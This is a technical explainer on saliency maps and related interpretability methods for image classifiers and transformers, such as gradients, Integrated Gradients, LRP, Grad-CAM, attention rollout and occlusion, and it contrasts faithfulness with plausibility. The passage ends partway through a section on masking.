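# Saliency maps, masking and generated images as explanations of neural network decisions

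## What the pictures show and who looks at them

A neural network that classifies images takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "reindeer". A person who read the millions of numbers in the calculation would have almost no idea why the photograph got that label. Several techniques turn part of the calculation into a picture. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of the photograph by its estimated influence on the output. Masking means hiding part of the photograph, or of every photograph in the training data, to see what changes. Feature visualisation means generating a new image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Engineers use these pictures to look for faults. Doctors and other people with no training in machine learning are also shown saliency maps as explanations of the network's decisions.

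### The parts of an image classifier

For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes might receive a photograph of a reindeer standing in snow. This example uses the dimensions of a network that Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs for *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The output is 1,000 scores, one per class, which a final step turns into probabilities that add up to one.

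The probability a network assigns to "reindeer" may rise only because its score for "elk" has fallen. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score rather than the probability when they generated images of a class.

This network has eight layers between its input and output. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and passes new ones on. A unit is the part of a layer that produces one of those new numbers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and typically sets the total to zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. After that the weights stay fixed, so the activations and scores depend only on the image.

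A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Suppose that brightening one pixel on the antlers by 0.01 raises the reindeer score by 0.03. The gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is then 3, and it would be negative if the score fell. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Explanation methods keep the weights fixed and use the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for all 150,528 pixel values. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of small changes only. Because the score is a highly nonlinear function of the input, a pixel's gradient may tell us little about what would happen if the pixel went from white to black.

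The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional network slides 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, across the image, so the same local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

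A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 pixels square (196 patches here), and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each patch draws on every other, so even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the photograph. An extra list, which belongs to no patch, gathers the information used to compute the class scores.

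To hide part of an image from a convolutional network, an engineer normally has to paint something over it. With a transformer, the engineer can drop the patch from the attention calculation instead, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did with breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Attention weights can also be displayed as a saliency map, but Poolpol and colleagues caution that the weights give only a partial view of how information flows and need not match a patch's importance.

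### Three questions about a network

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input matter. For the reindeer photograph, it might give high attributions (scores for the individual parts) to the antlers and low ones to the sky. But "matter" can mean more than one thing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for, and separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". Antlers may be a good reason for "reindeer", but elk have them too, so the reason for "reindeer and not elk" must be elsewhere in the picture.

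Engineers use masking to find out what happens when part of an image is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability and changed the top label to "tennis ball". Engineers can also mask the training data by hiding the same kind of content in every photograph, then train a new network and check how well it does. This shows whether a network can learn the task without that content, but not whether an existing network uses it.

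Feature visualisation is used to find out what a unit responds to. One method is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most, but it is often hard to see what they have in common. Zeiler and Fergus found one such set of image patches that seemed unrelated until a reconstruction of the activating pattern showed the grass in the background. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started from random noise instead of photographs. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changed the pixel values slightly in that direction, and repeated the step until the activation stopped rising.

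Knowing what a unit responds to is not enough to know what a decision depends on. In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the top convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network was to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

The techniques also differ in scope. A saliency map, or a test with a grey square, explains one decision. A generated image is not tied to a particular photograph and describes something about the model as a whole. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, show why explanations of single decisions can differ from a description of the whole model. They trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others. Petal size mattered for both of the others, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* flowers had smaller petals than *versicolor*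 and *virginica* flowers had larger ones. An average over all the flowers can cancel out such differences. Similarly, a map for one picture of a reindeer does not establish how the classifier treats reindeer in general.

Most of this work dates from 2009 to 2013. Erhan and colleagues described their method in June 2009, using networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes. That December, Baehrens and colleagues proposed gradients as explanations of single decisions, demonstrating them on classifiers that were not neural networks. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2010. In 2012 a convolutional network achieved an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 26.1% for its nearest rival, and researchers wanted to know how such networks worked. Zeiler and Fergus published their grey-square tests in November 2013.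 Simonyan and colleagues published gradient-based saliency maps and generated images for ImageNet classes that December.

### The older meaning of "saliency"

Vision scientists had used the term long before. They call a thing salient if it catches the eye, like a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, an example from Itti and Koch's *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (2001). Itti and Koch trace the saliency map to a 1985 model by Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman, in which it records how conspicuous each place in a scene is. Itti, Koch and Niebur turned the idea into a working program in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998). The program computes 42 maps of local contrast in brightness, colour and orientation, merges them into one, and moves a simulated focus of attention from the highest peak to the next highest. In one photograph the focus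 went first to an orange telephone box.

That program has no classes and does not decide what the scene contains. Its map is accurate if it predicts where people's attention will go, whereas an explanatory saliency map is accurate if it describes the model correctly. The two are easy to confuse because they look alike, but a dark reindeer against white snow would stand out on the older kind of map regardless of what any classifier did with the photograph.

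### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes the model's output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction for language-processing systems and complain that researchers often fail to separate the two clearly.

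A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented case shows. Suppose that nearly all the reindeer in the training data stood in snow and nearly all the cows on grass. The classifier gives the reindeer photograph a probability of 0.94 for "reindeer". When an engineer replaces the snow with a meadow but leaves the animal unchanged, the probability falls to 0.15. When the engineer restores the snow and paints more of it over the animal, the probability is 0.91. The model relies on the snow and hardly at all on the reindeer. Yet the saliency map for the original photograph shows a warm patch over the animal, perhaps because the mapping method responds to strong edges and the animal has most of them. The map looks convincing but misrepresents what the model uses. A map that highlighted the snow would expose the fault, though most viewers would think the map was broken. Snow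 is a spurious feature here because it occurs with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A well-known experiment with huskies and wolves used a real classifier with the same weakness.

Medical images carry the same risk. Poolpol and colleagues warn that a heat map can highlight a lesion even when altering that region barely changes the prediction. In the malignant case they show, all the methods that explain a particular class marked the lesion. Yet the same methods performed very differently across the test set when the researchers removed the patches each method had ranked highest.

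Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because a person can supply the standard. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats a pneumonia heat map as plausible if it matches the areas where a radiologist would expect to see the disease. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared saliency maps for chest X-rays with one radiologist's gaze, recorded by eye-tracking. They trained a vision transformer in two ways, once adjusting all its pretrained weights and once keeping nearly all of them fixed. The second version matched the radiologist's gaze better (0.65 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1) but classified fewer X-rays correctly (73.8% against 81.3%). Comparing maps with gaze does not test which parts of the image the model relied on, so it cannot show that a map is faithful.

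Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful viewer cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation's usefulness does not prove it is faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

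Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, and these tests depend on their own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still counts faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

### Who looks at the pictures

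A picture's usefulness depends partly on what the viewer can do next. An engineer, here anyone who builds, tests or audits the model, can follow it up by swapping the snow for grass, running a thousand more photographs or retraining the model. Zeiler and Fergus did something like this with an earlier network. Their pictures of its first two layers showed gaps in the patterns it detected and artefacts from filters that moved in steps of four pixels. They shrank the filters, halved the step, and got a more accurate network. A misleading picture wastes some of an engineer's time, but the next experiment can correct the mistake.

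Domain experts know the subject but usually not how the model works. Some can use an explanation to change the thing the model is judging, rather than the model itself. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists modifying a candidate drug, for whom an explanation that points to a toxic part of the molecule suggests what to change. Their explanations agreed with what chemists already knew about toxic chemical groups. A radiologist can only compare the map with the scan and give the model's output more or less weight. Poolpol and colleagues observe that clinicians mainly want to know whether a map shows plausible signs of disease, which is reasonable but doesn't establish what the model relied on.

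A lay user, such as someone identifying a bird with a phone, has neither access to the model nor expertise. After seeing the map, this person can accept the label, reject it or seek a second opinion. If a neat heat map over the bird makes a wrong label more convincing, the result is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output.

People affected by a decision may not be users. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The defendant can at most dispute the decision, and to do that needs to know what the model relied on and whether a different fact would have changed the result. Even a faithful heat map gives only part of this information. It can show that a region of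 a patient's scan influenced the result without showing whether the region's shape, brightness or texture made the difference, and the patient cannot run a test to find out.

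## Saliency maps computed from a network's internal signals

An engineer with access to a network's weights can compute a saliency map without hiding any part of the photograph. Most of the methods for this began as repairs to an earlier method, and each repair changed what a bright pixel means. Two maps of the same reindeer can therefore differ without either being a miscalculation. (LIME, SHAP and RISE, three well-known alternatives, mostly work from outside the network by altering the input.)

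### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, ignored the signs, and kept the largest of the three. With S for the class score and xᵢ for one colour value, the formula is:

brightness of a pixel = the largest |∂S/∂xᵢ| among its three colour values

Computing the whole map takes one backward pass. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it in the image would move the score more than the same change to a dim pixel would. This does not mean that the pixel contributed to the score. Because the map drops the gradient's sign, it also doesn't show whether brightening the pixel in the image would raise or lower the score.

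*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for dropping the signs of the gradients. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". In the paper's experiments, absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

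The colour scale also affects how readable the map is. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map may come out almost entirely black unless the engineer caps them. Smilkov and colleagues suggest a cap at the 99th percentile.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, so they used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour to extend the highlighted area to the rest. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained without any boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%.

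### Gradient times input

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a financial example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and the capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Yet the first produces $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions.

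The same multiplication gives a saliency map, still at the cost of one backward pass:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

A high positive value means that setting xᵢ to zero would lower the score by that amount if the gradient stayed constant along the way. The gradient is constant for the investments but usually not in a neural network, so there the attribution is an extrapolation from the slope at one point.

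Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values implicitly makes zero the baseline, the value that stands for "nothing here". If zero encodes black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that the map for a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly. They also warn that the multiplication copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper for reasons that partly have nothing to do with the network.

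### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both formulas can fail completely on a very small network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use one with a single input and the output

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves all other numbers unchanged. For any x, it gives the larger of x and 0, or max(x, 0).

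Suppose a function has one input, x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 2. The input therefore produced the whole output. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore assign no influence to the only input.

This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so slightly more or less of it doesn't change the output. An image classifier could behave the same way if a reindeer's antlers were so clear that the score had levelled off. The antlers would then be dark on the map because the evidence for them was so strong.

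Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the gradients along the whole route from the baseline to the input. With b for the baseline, the formula is:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 while x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 while x goes from 1 to 2, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

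For a photograph with a black baseline, the engineer makes a series of copies that brighten in equal steps from black to the original. The engineer then computes the gradients for each copy, averages them, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the pixel scores within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

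The method has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This difference is the correct value to compare their sum with. If the reindeer score is 12 for the photograph and 0.5 for a black image, the attributions must add up to 11.5. Gradient times input does not have this property. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit whose output is zero until its input passes 10 and then increases by the same amount as the input. Just above 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the output is barely more than zero.

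Completeness fixes the total only after someone has chosen the baseline. Here is the small network again, with the input still at 2:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Average gradient from baseline to input | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The network and the input are the same in every row, but the attribution ranges from 2 to 0 because each row uses a different baseline. An Integrated Gradients map therefore cannot be fully interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

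Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and use a black image for photographs. They note that an image of random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges. The baseline needs both properties because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scored zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, traces of it would show up in the map. A black baseline still gives the black ball no attribution, since xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel. A white baseline would reveal the ball but hide the white background.

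A bright pixel in an Integrated Gradients map is one whose change from its baseline value to its actual value accounts for a large share of the change in score, when all the pixels change together at the same rate. In a scan of a diabetic patient's retina, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of the lesions and negative values inside them, and concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. Strictly, the negative values show that the colours inside the lesions lowered the score compared with a black baseline.

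Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, but other routes also satisfy completeness and can divide the credit differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the line. If the inputs switch on one at a time, the second gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each input 1/2. SHAP is based on this averaging, which comes from the economics of cost sharing. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

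They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and give new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this strengthens the case for the method, but each such proof still fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so the engineer still has to choose them.

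A pixel's attribution does not predict how the output would change if the pixel were removed. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each. Removing either input changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap, while removing both lowers the output by 1. One number per pixel can't record how pixels depend on each other, and Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the main gradient methods can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

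### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the speckle might accurately show pixels the network depends on, or that the gradient might fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one image is nearly meaningless. To examine the second explanation, they moved in tiny steps from one photograph to another that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably.

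Their method, SmoothGrad, averages over these fluctuations:

SmoothGrad map = the average of the gradient maps for n copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, with little improvement beyond 50 copies. Each copy needs its own backward pass. A bright pixel means that the score is sensitive to that pixel on average across slightly noisy versions of the photograph, not that the pixel contributed to the score. SmoothGrad does not help with saturation, because the small network's output is as flat at 1.9 and 2.1 as it is at x = 2. Averaging Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies can address both noise and saturation, but it multiplies the amount of computation.

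The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is weak. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but this is a judgement of plausibility. If the network did rely on scattered pixels, smoothing would make the map more pleasing but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also traces a side effect of the added noise to copies with values outside the valid range, such as a pixel brighter than white. In one experiment, up to 12.62% of the noise came from this source.

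### Guided backpropagation

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change the backward pass itself. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, differs from the plain gradient only at the ReLU steps. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a unit whose input was negative. Deconvolution, the technique behind Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions, ignores the unit's input and blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation blocks both:

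| Input to the unit | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A guided backpropagation map takes one backward pass to compute and is often sharp enough to show separate hairs and whiskers. But *Striving for Simplicity* states that the result is not a true gradient. A pixel is prominent only if some path connects it to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive (*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2023). Brightening a prominent pixel would not necessarily raise the score. If one path contributes 2 to the gradient and another −3, the true gradient is −1, but guided backpropagation may discard the second path and give 2.

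Evidence against a class can vanish altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a network with two inputs in which ReLU acts on each input first, and the output is then

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and raising x₂ to 1.5 lowers the output to 0.5. Guided backpropagation still gives x₂ an attribution of zero, because it blocks the negative signal travelling back to x₂. It also fails on min(x, 1), because the signal reaching the ReLU is always −1. The attribution is therefore zero even at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient correctly gives 1.

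Guided backpropagation can also fail to distinguish between two objects in the same photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied it to a picture of a cat and a dog and got nearly identical maps for the two classes. Such maps can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the evidence against a class. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score, call it relevance, and divide it among the units of the layer below. Each of those units divides its share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. In the basic rule, a unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what each lower unit sent up to it:

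share of lower unit i = (activation of i × weight from i) ÷ (the sum of these products over all the lower units) × relevance of the upper unit

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 3 received 4, 3 and −1 from three units in the layer below, a total of 6. The three lower units get proportional shares of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to 3. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. Red usually marks positive relevance and blue negative.

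A bright red pixel means that the chosen rule assigned it a large positive share of the score, not that the score would fall by that amount without the pixel. The choice of rule matters because Bach and colleagues define LRP by its conservation of relevance from layer to layer, and many ways of dividing the score meet that condition. The basic rule also breaks down when the sum in the denominator is close to zero, so a common version, the ε-rule, adds a small number to it. Rules can also differ between layers, so calling a picture "an LRP map" does not fully describe how it was made. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, uses the ε-rule for the final layer and a different rule for the convolutional layers.

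The division can also depend on details of the network that don't affect its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two-input network above with another that subtracts 1 from x₁ before the first ReLU instead of after it. The two give the same output for every pair of inputs. With inputs of 3 and 1, Bach and colleagues' basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only gradients of the overall function.

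Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. The rule can therefore assign no relevance to an input where the function is flat, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with stepping over flat regions. In the version Ancona and colleagues analyzed, the constants that units add to their totals also receive a share of the relevance. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the hidden unit is off, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none.

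Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT solves this by passing down differences from a baseline. When x goes from 0 to 2, the hidden unit falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT attributes the output's rise to the hidden unit's fall, and that fall to x, so x gets an attribution of 1. A pixel is bright if its difference from the baseline received a large share of the difference in score. DeepLIFT shares a fault with LRP, in that it can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs. But it needs only one backward pass after a forward pass for the baseline, and Ancona and colleagues found that its results usually correlated very highly with those of Integrated Gradients. The exception was networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness.

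### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in exchange for a map that changes with the class. Selvaraju and colleagues work at the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its units respond to recognisable parts of objects but still keep track of where those parts are. Each of the layer's filters forms a channel, whose activations across the image make up a small grid called a feature map. The method has five steps:

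1. Run the photograph through the network and store the feature maps Aₖ, one for each channel k.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every activation in these maps.
3. Average the gradients within each channel. The average, αₖ, is that channel's weight for the class.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).
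5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. The first channel responds to branching shapes. Its activation is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and its weight for "reindeer" is 0.5. The second responds to grass. Its activation is 2 in both bottom cells and 0 elsewhere, and its weight for "reindeer" is −0.3. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −0.6 in both bottom cells. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the top left cell highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

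The maps are coarse because the grid has few cells. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps are 14 by 14, so each number stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels square. The unit behind each number responds to an area larger than that block. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces the soft, rounded blobs in the finished picture. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers distinguished classes much less well.

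A bright area means that channels with a positive average effect on the class score were strongly active around there. Not every pixel in the area necessarily mattered, and its exact outline may not be informative. A dark area may contain evidence against the class. The averaging in the third step can also remove an important channel from the map. If the channel's gradient is 1 in one half of the grid and −1 in the other, its weight is zero. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Saturation remains a problem for both methods, because their gradients are also zero when the score is flat.

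Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only on networks that averaged each feature map just before the output. Converting VGG to that design meant retraining it and raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM requires no change to the network. In a test of how well boxes drawn from the maps located the main object, its error was 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for the plain gradient. This test, like the contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered, measured how well the maps located the object, but a network may base its decision on something else in the image.

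Selvaraju and colleagues recovered detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes of a tiger cat and leaves out the dog beside it. A pixel is bright only if it is bright in both maps, so Guided Grad-CAM also misses the negative evidence that guided backpropagation misses.

### Attention in transformers

Vision transformers seem to provide a saliency map without extra computation, since every layer already computes attention weights. An engineer can read off the weights between the image patches and the class token, the extra vector used to compute the class scores, and colour each patch by its weight. This takes no backward pass. For an image 224 pixels square and patches 16 pixels square, the map is a 14 by 14 grid.

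A bright patch in such a map means that the extra list gave a high weight to that patch's list in the last layer, but by then that list may consist largely of information from other patches. Attention rollout is meant to trace this information back to the patches it came from by multiplying the weights of successive layers. If the extra list puts a weight of 0.6 on patch A in the second layer, and patch A puts 0.5 on patch B in the first, this route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B's total. In a rollout map, a bright patch means that a lot of attention leads back to it across all the layers. Poolpol and colleagues describe rollout as empirically motivated and without a theoretical justification.

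Neither version measures importance, because an attention weight sets how much of a patch's information is used but doesn't determine how that information affects the score. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for models that produce text. In each layer, a patch's direct contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its transformed information on the output score. For example, if a patch of snow has a weight of 0.7 and its information would add 0.1 to the score at full strength, it contributes 0.07. A patch of antler with a weight of 0.2, whose information would add 2, contributes 0.4, almost six times as much. If the snow's information would lower the score, its high weight would mark evidence against the class. The weights are also the same whichever class the engineer asks about, so one attention map would have to explain both "reindeer"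 and "elk".

Weighting attention by gradients makes the map specific to a class. Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by the gradients of a class score, and Gradient Attention Rollout does so while combining the layers. In these maps, a bright patch means that attention to it was high and that a small increase in that attention would raise the class score. The brightness does not measure everything the patch contributed, because information also changes between the attention steps and the gradient can saturate. Grad-CAM also works on transformers if the patches are treated as the cells of a feature map, and a bright patch then means the same as a bright cell does in a convolutional network.

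Poolpol and colleagues tested class-specific methods on breast scans by removing the patches each method ranked highest, and Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did best. Most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged the gradient maps over all the classes to make them comparable with plain attention. At least in this case, the gradients seem to have helped largely by supplying information about the class.

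### Models that write about images

A model that answers questions about a photograph produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new set of scores for each token. There is therefore no single class score to explain, and each saliency map has to be computed for a particular token. Gradient methods need another backward pass for every token, which takes a lot of computation when the answer is long.

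Gong and colleagues avoid the backward pass by using the direct contributions described above, since the model already computes nearly everything needed while generating the text. They add up each patch's contributions over all the layers and discard the negative ones. A patch is bright if its information, carried by attention, directly raised the score of the token being explained. The map leaves out influence that reached the token indirectly, through other tokens or later processing. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be less faithful than gradient-based ones, but cite earlier findings that the indirect part is small.

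Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To trace the image's influence through this reasoning, Gong and colleagues multiply the attention from reasoning to image by the attention from answer to reasoning, much as in rollout. They use the product in place of the ordinary attention weights and add up the maps for all the answer's tokens. A bright patch in the final map means that information could flow from there to the answer through the written reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning is sound or that the model would have answered differently without it.

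To test the maps for single tokens, they removed the highest-ranked 5% of pixels from photographs and measured how probable the model's original caption still was, on a scale where the intact photograph scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. The score fell to 71 with their maps, compared with 76 for a version of LRP adapted to transformers, 84 for raw attention and 86 for Grad-CAM. The adapted LRP did slightly better than their method in some tests that restored pixels to a blank image.

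They then used the combined maps to train the model. Each of the 8,080 training questions came with a box marking the relevant part of the image. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and they rewarded each answer for being correct, for having the right format, and for the share of its saliency map that fell inside the box. Training made the better-rewarded answers more likely. In the larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, the share inside the box rose from 19% to 30%. Accuracy on nine sets of questions averaged 1.5% higher than with the same training without the saliency reward.

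The gain in accuracy suggests that the reward taught the model something useful about where to find answers. A box records where a person thinks the evidence is, so agreement with the boxes measures a map's plausibility, though Gong and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithful reasoning. If a model based its answer on a misleading caption at the edge of the picture, a faithful map would highlight the caption, and this training would penalise the model for it. Gong and colleagues ran their pixel-removal tests on the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before it had been rewarded for the position of its maps, so the tests don't show whether the retrained model's maps are faithful. After such training, a map that falls inside the box is partly a result of the reward, and an engineer who wants to know what the model relies on has to test it again.

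## Hiding parts of the input

Without access to a classifier's weights, an engineer cannot compute gradients but can still hide part of a photograph, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. This comes close to testing directly whether the classifier relies on a feature, since it makes a large change to the feature and records the effect. The method's weakness is that something has to fill the hidden part, and the classifier responds to the filling as well.

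Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, identified 26 methods that explain a model by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Any option for one of these choices can be combined with any option for the others. In a longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the same researchers built and compared more than 60 new combinations.

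### What fills the hidden area

Zeiler and Fergus covered part of each photograph with a sliding grey square. Their network subtracts the average training image from every photograph, so a mid-grey patch gives an input close to zero. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims hidden pixels to zero. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the photograph into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) and greys some of them out. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) tries a constant colour and random noise but mostly uses blur.

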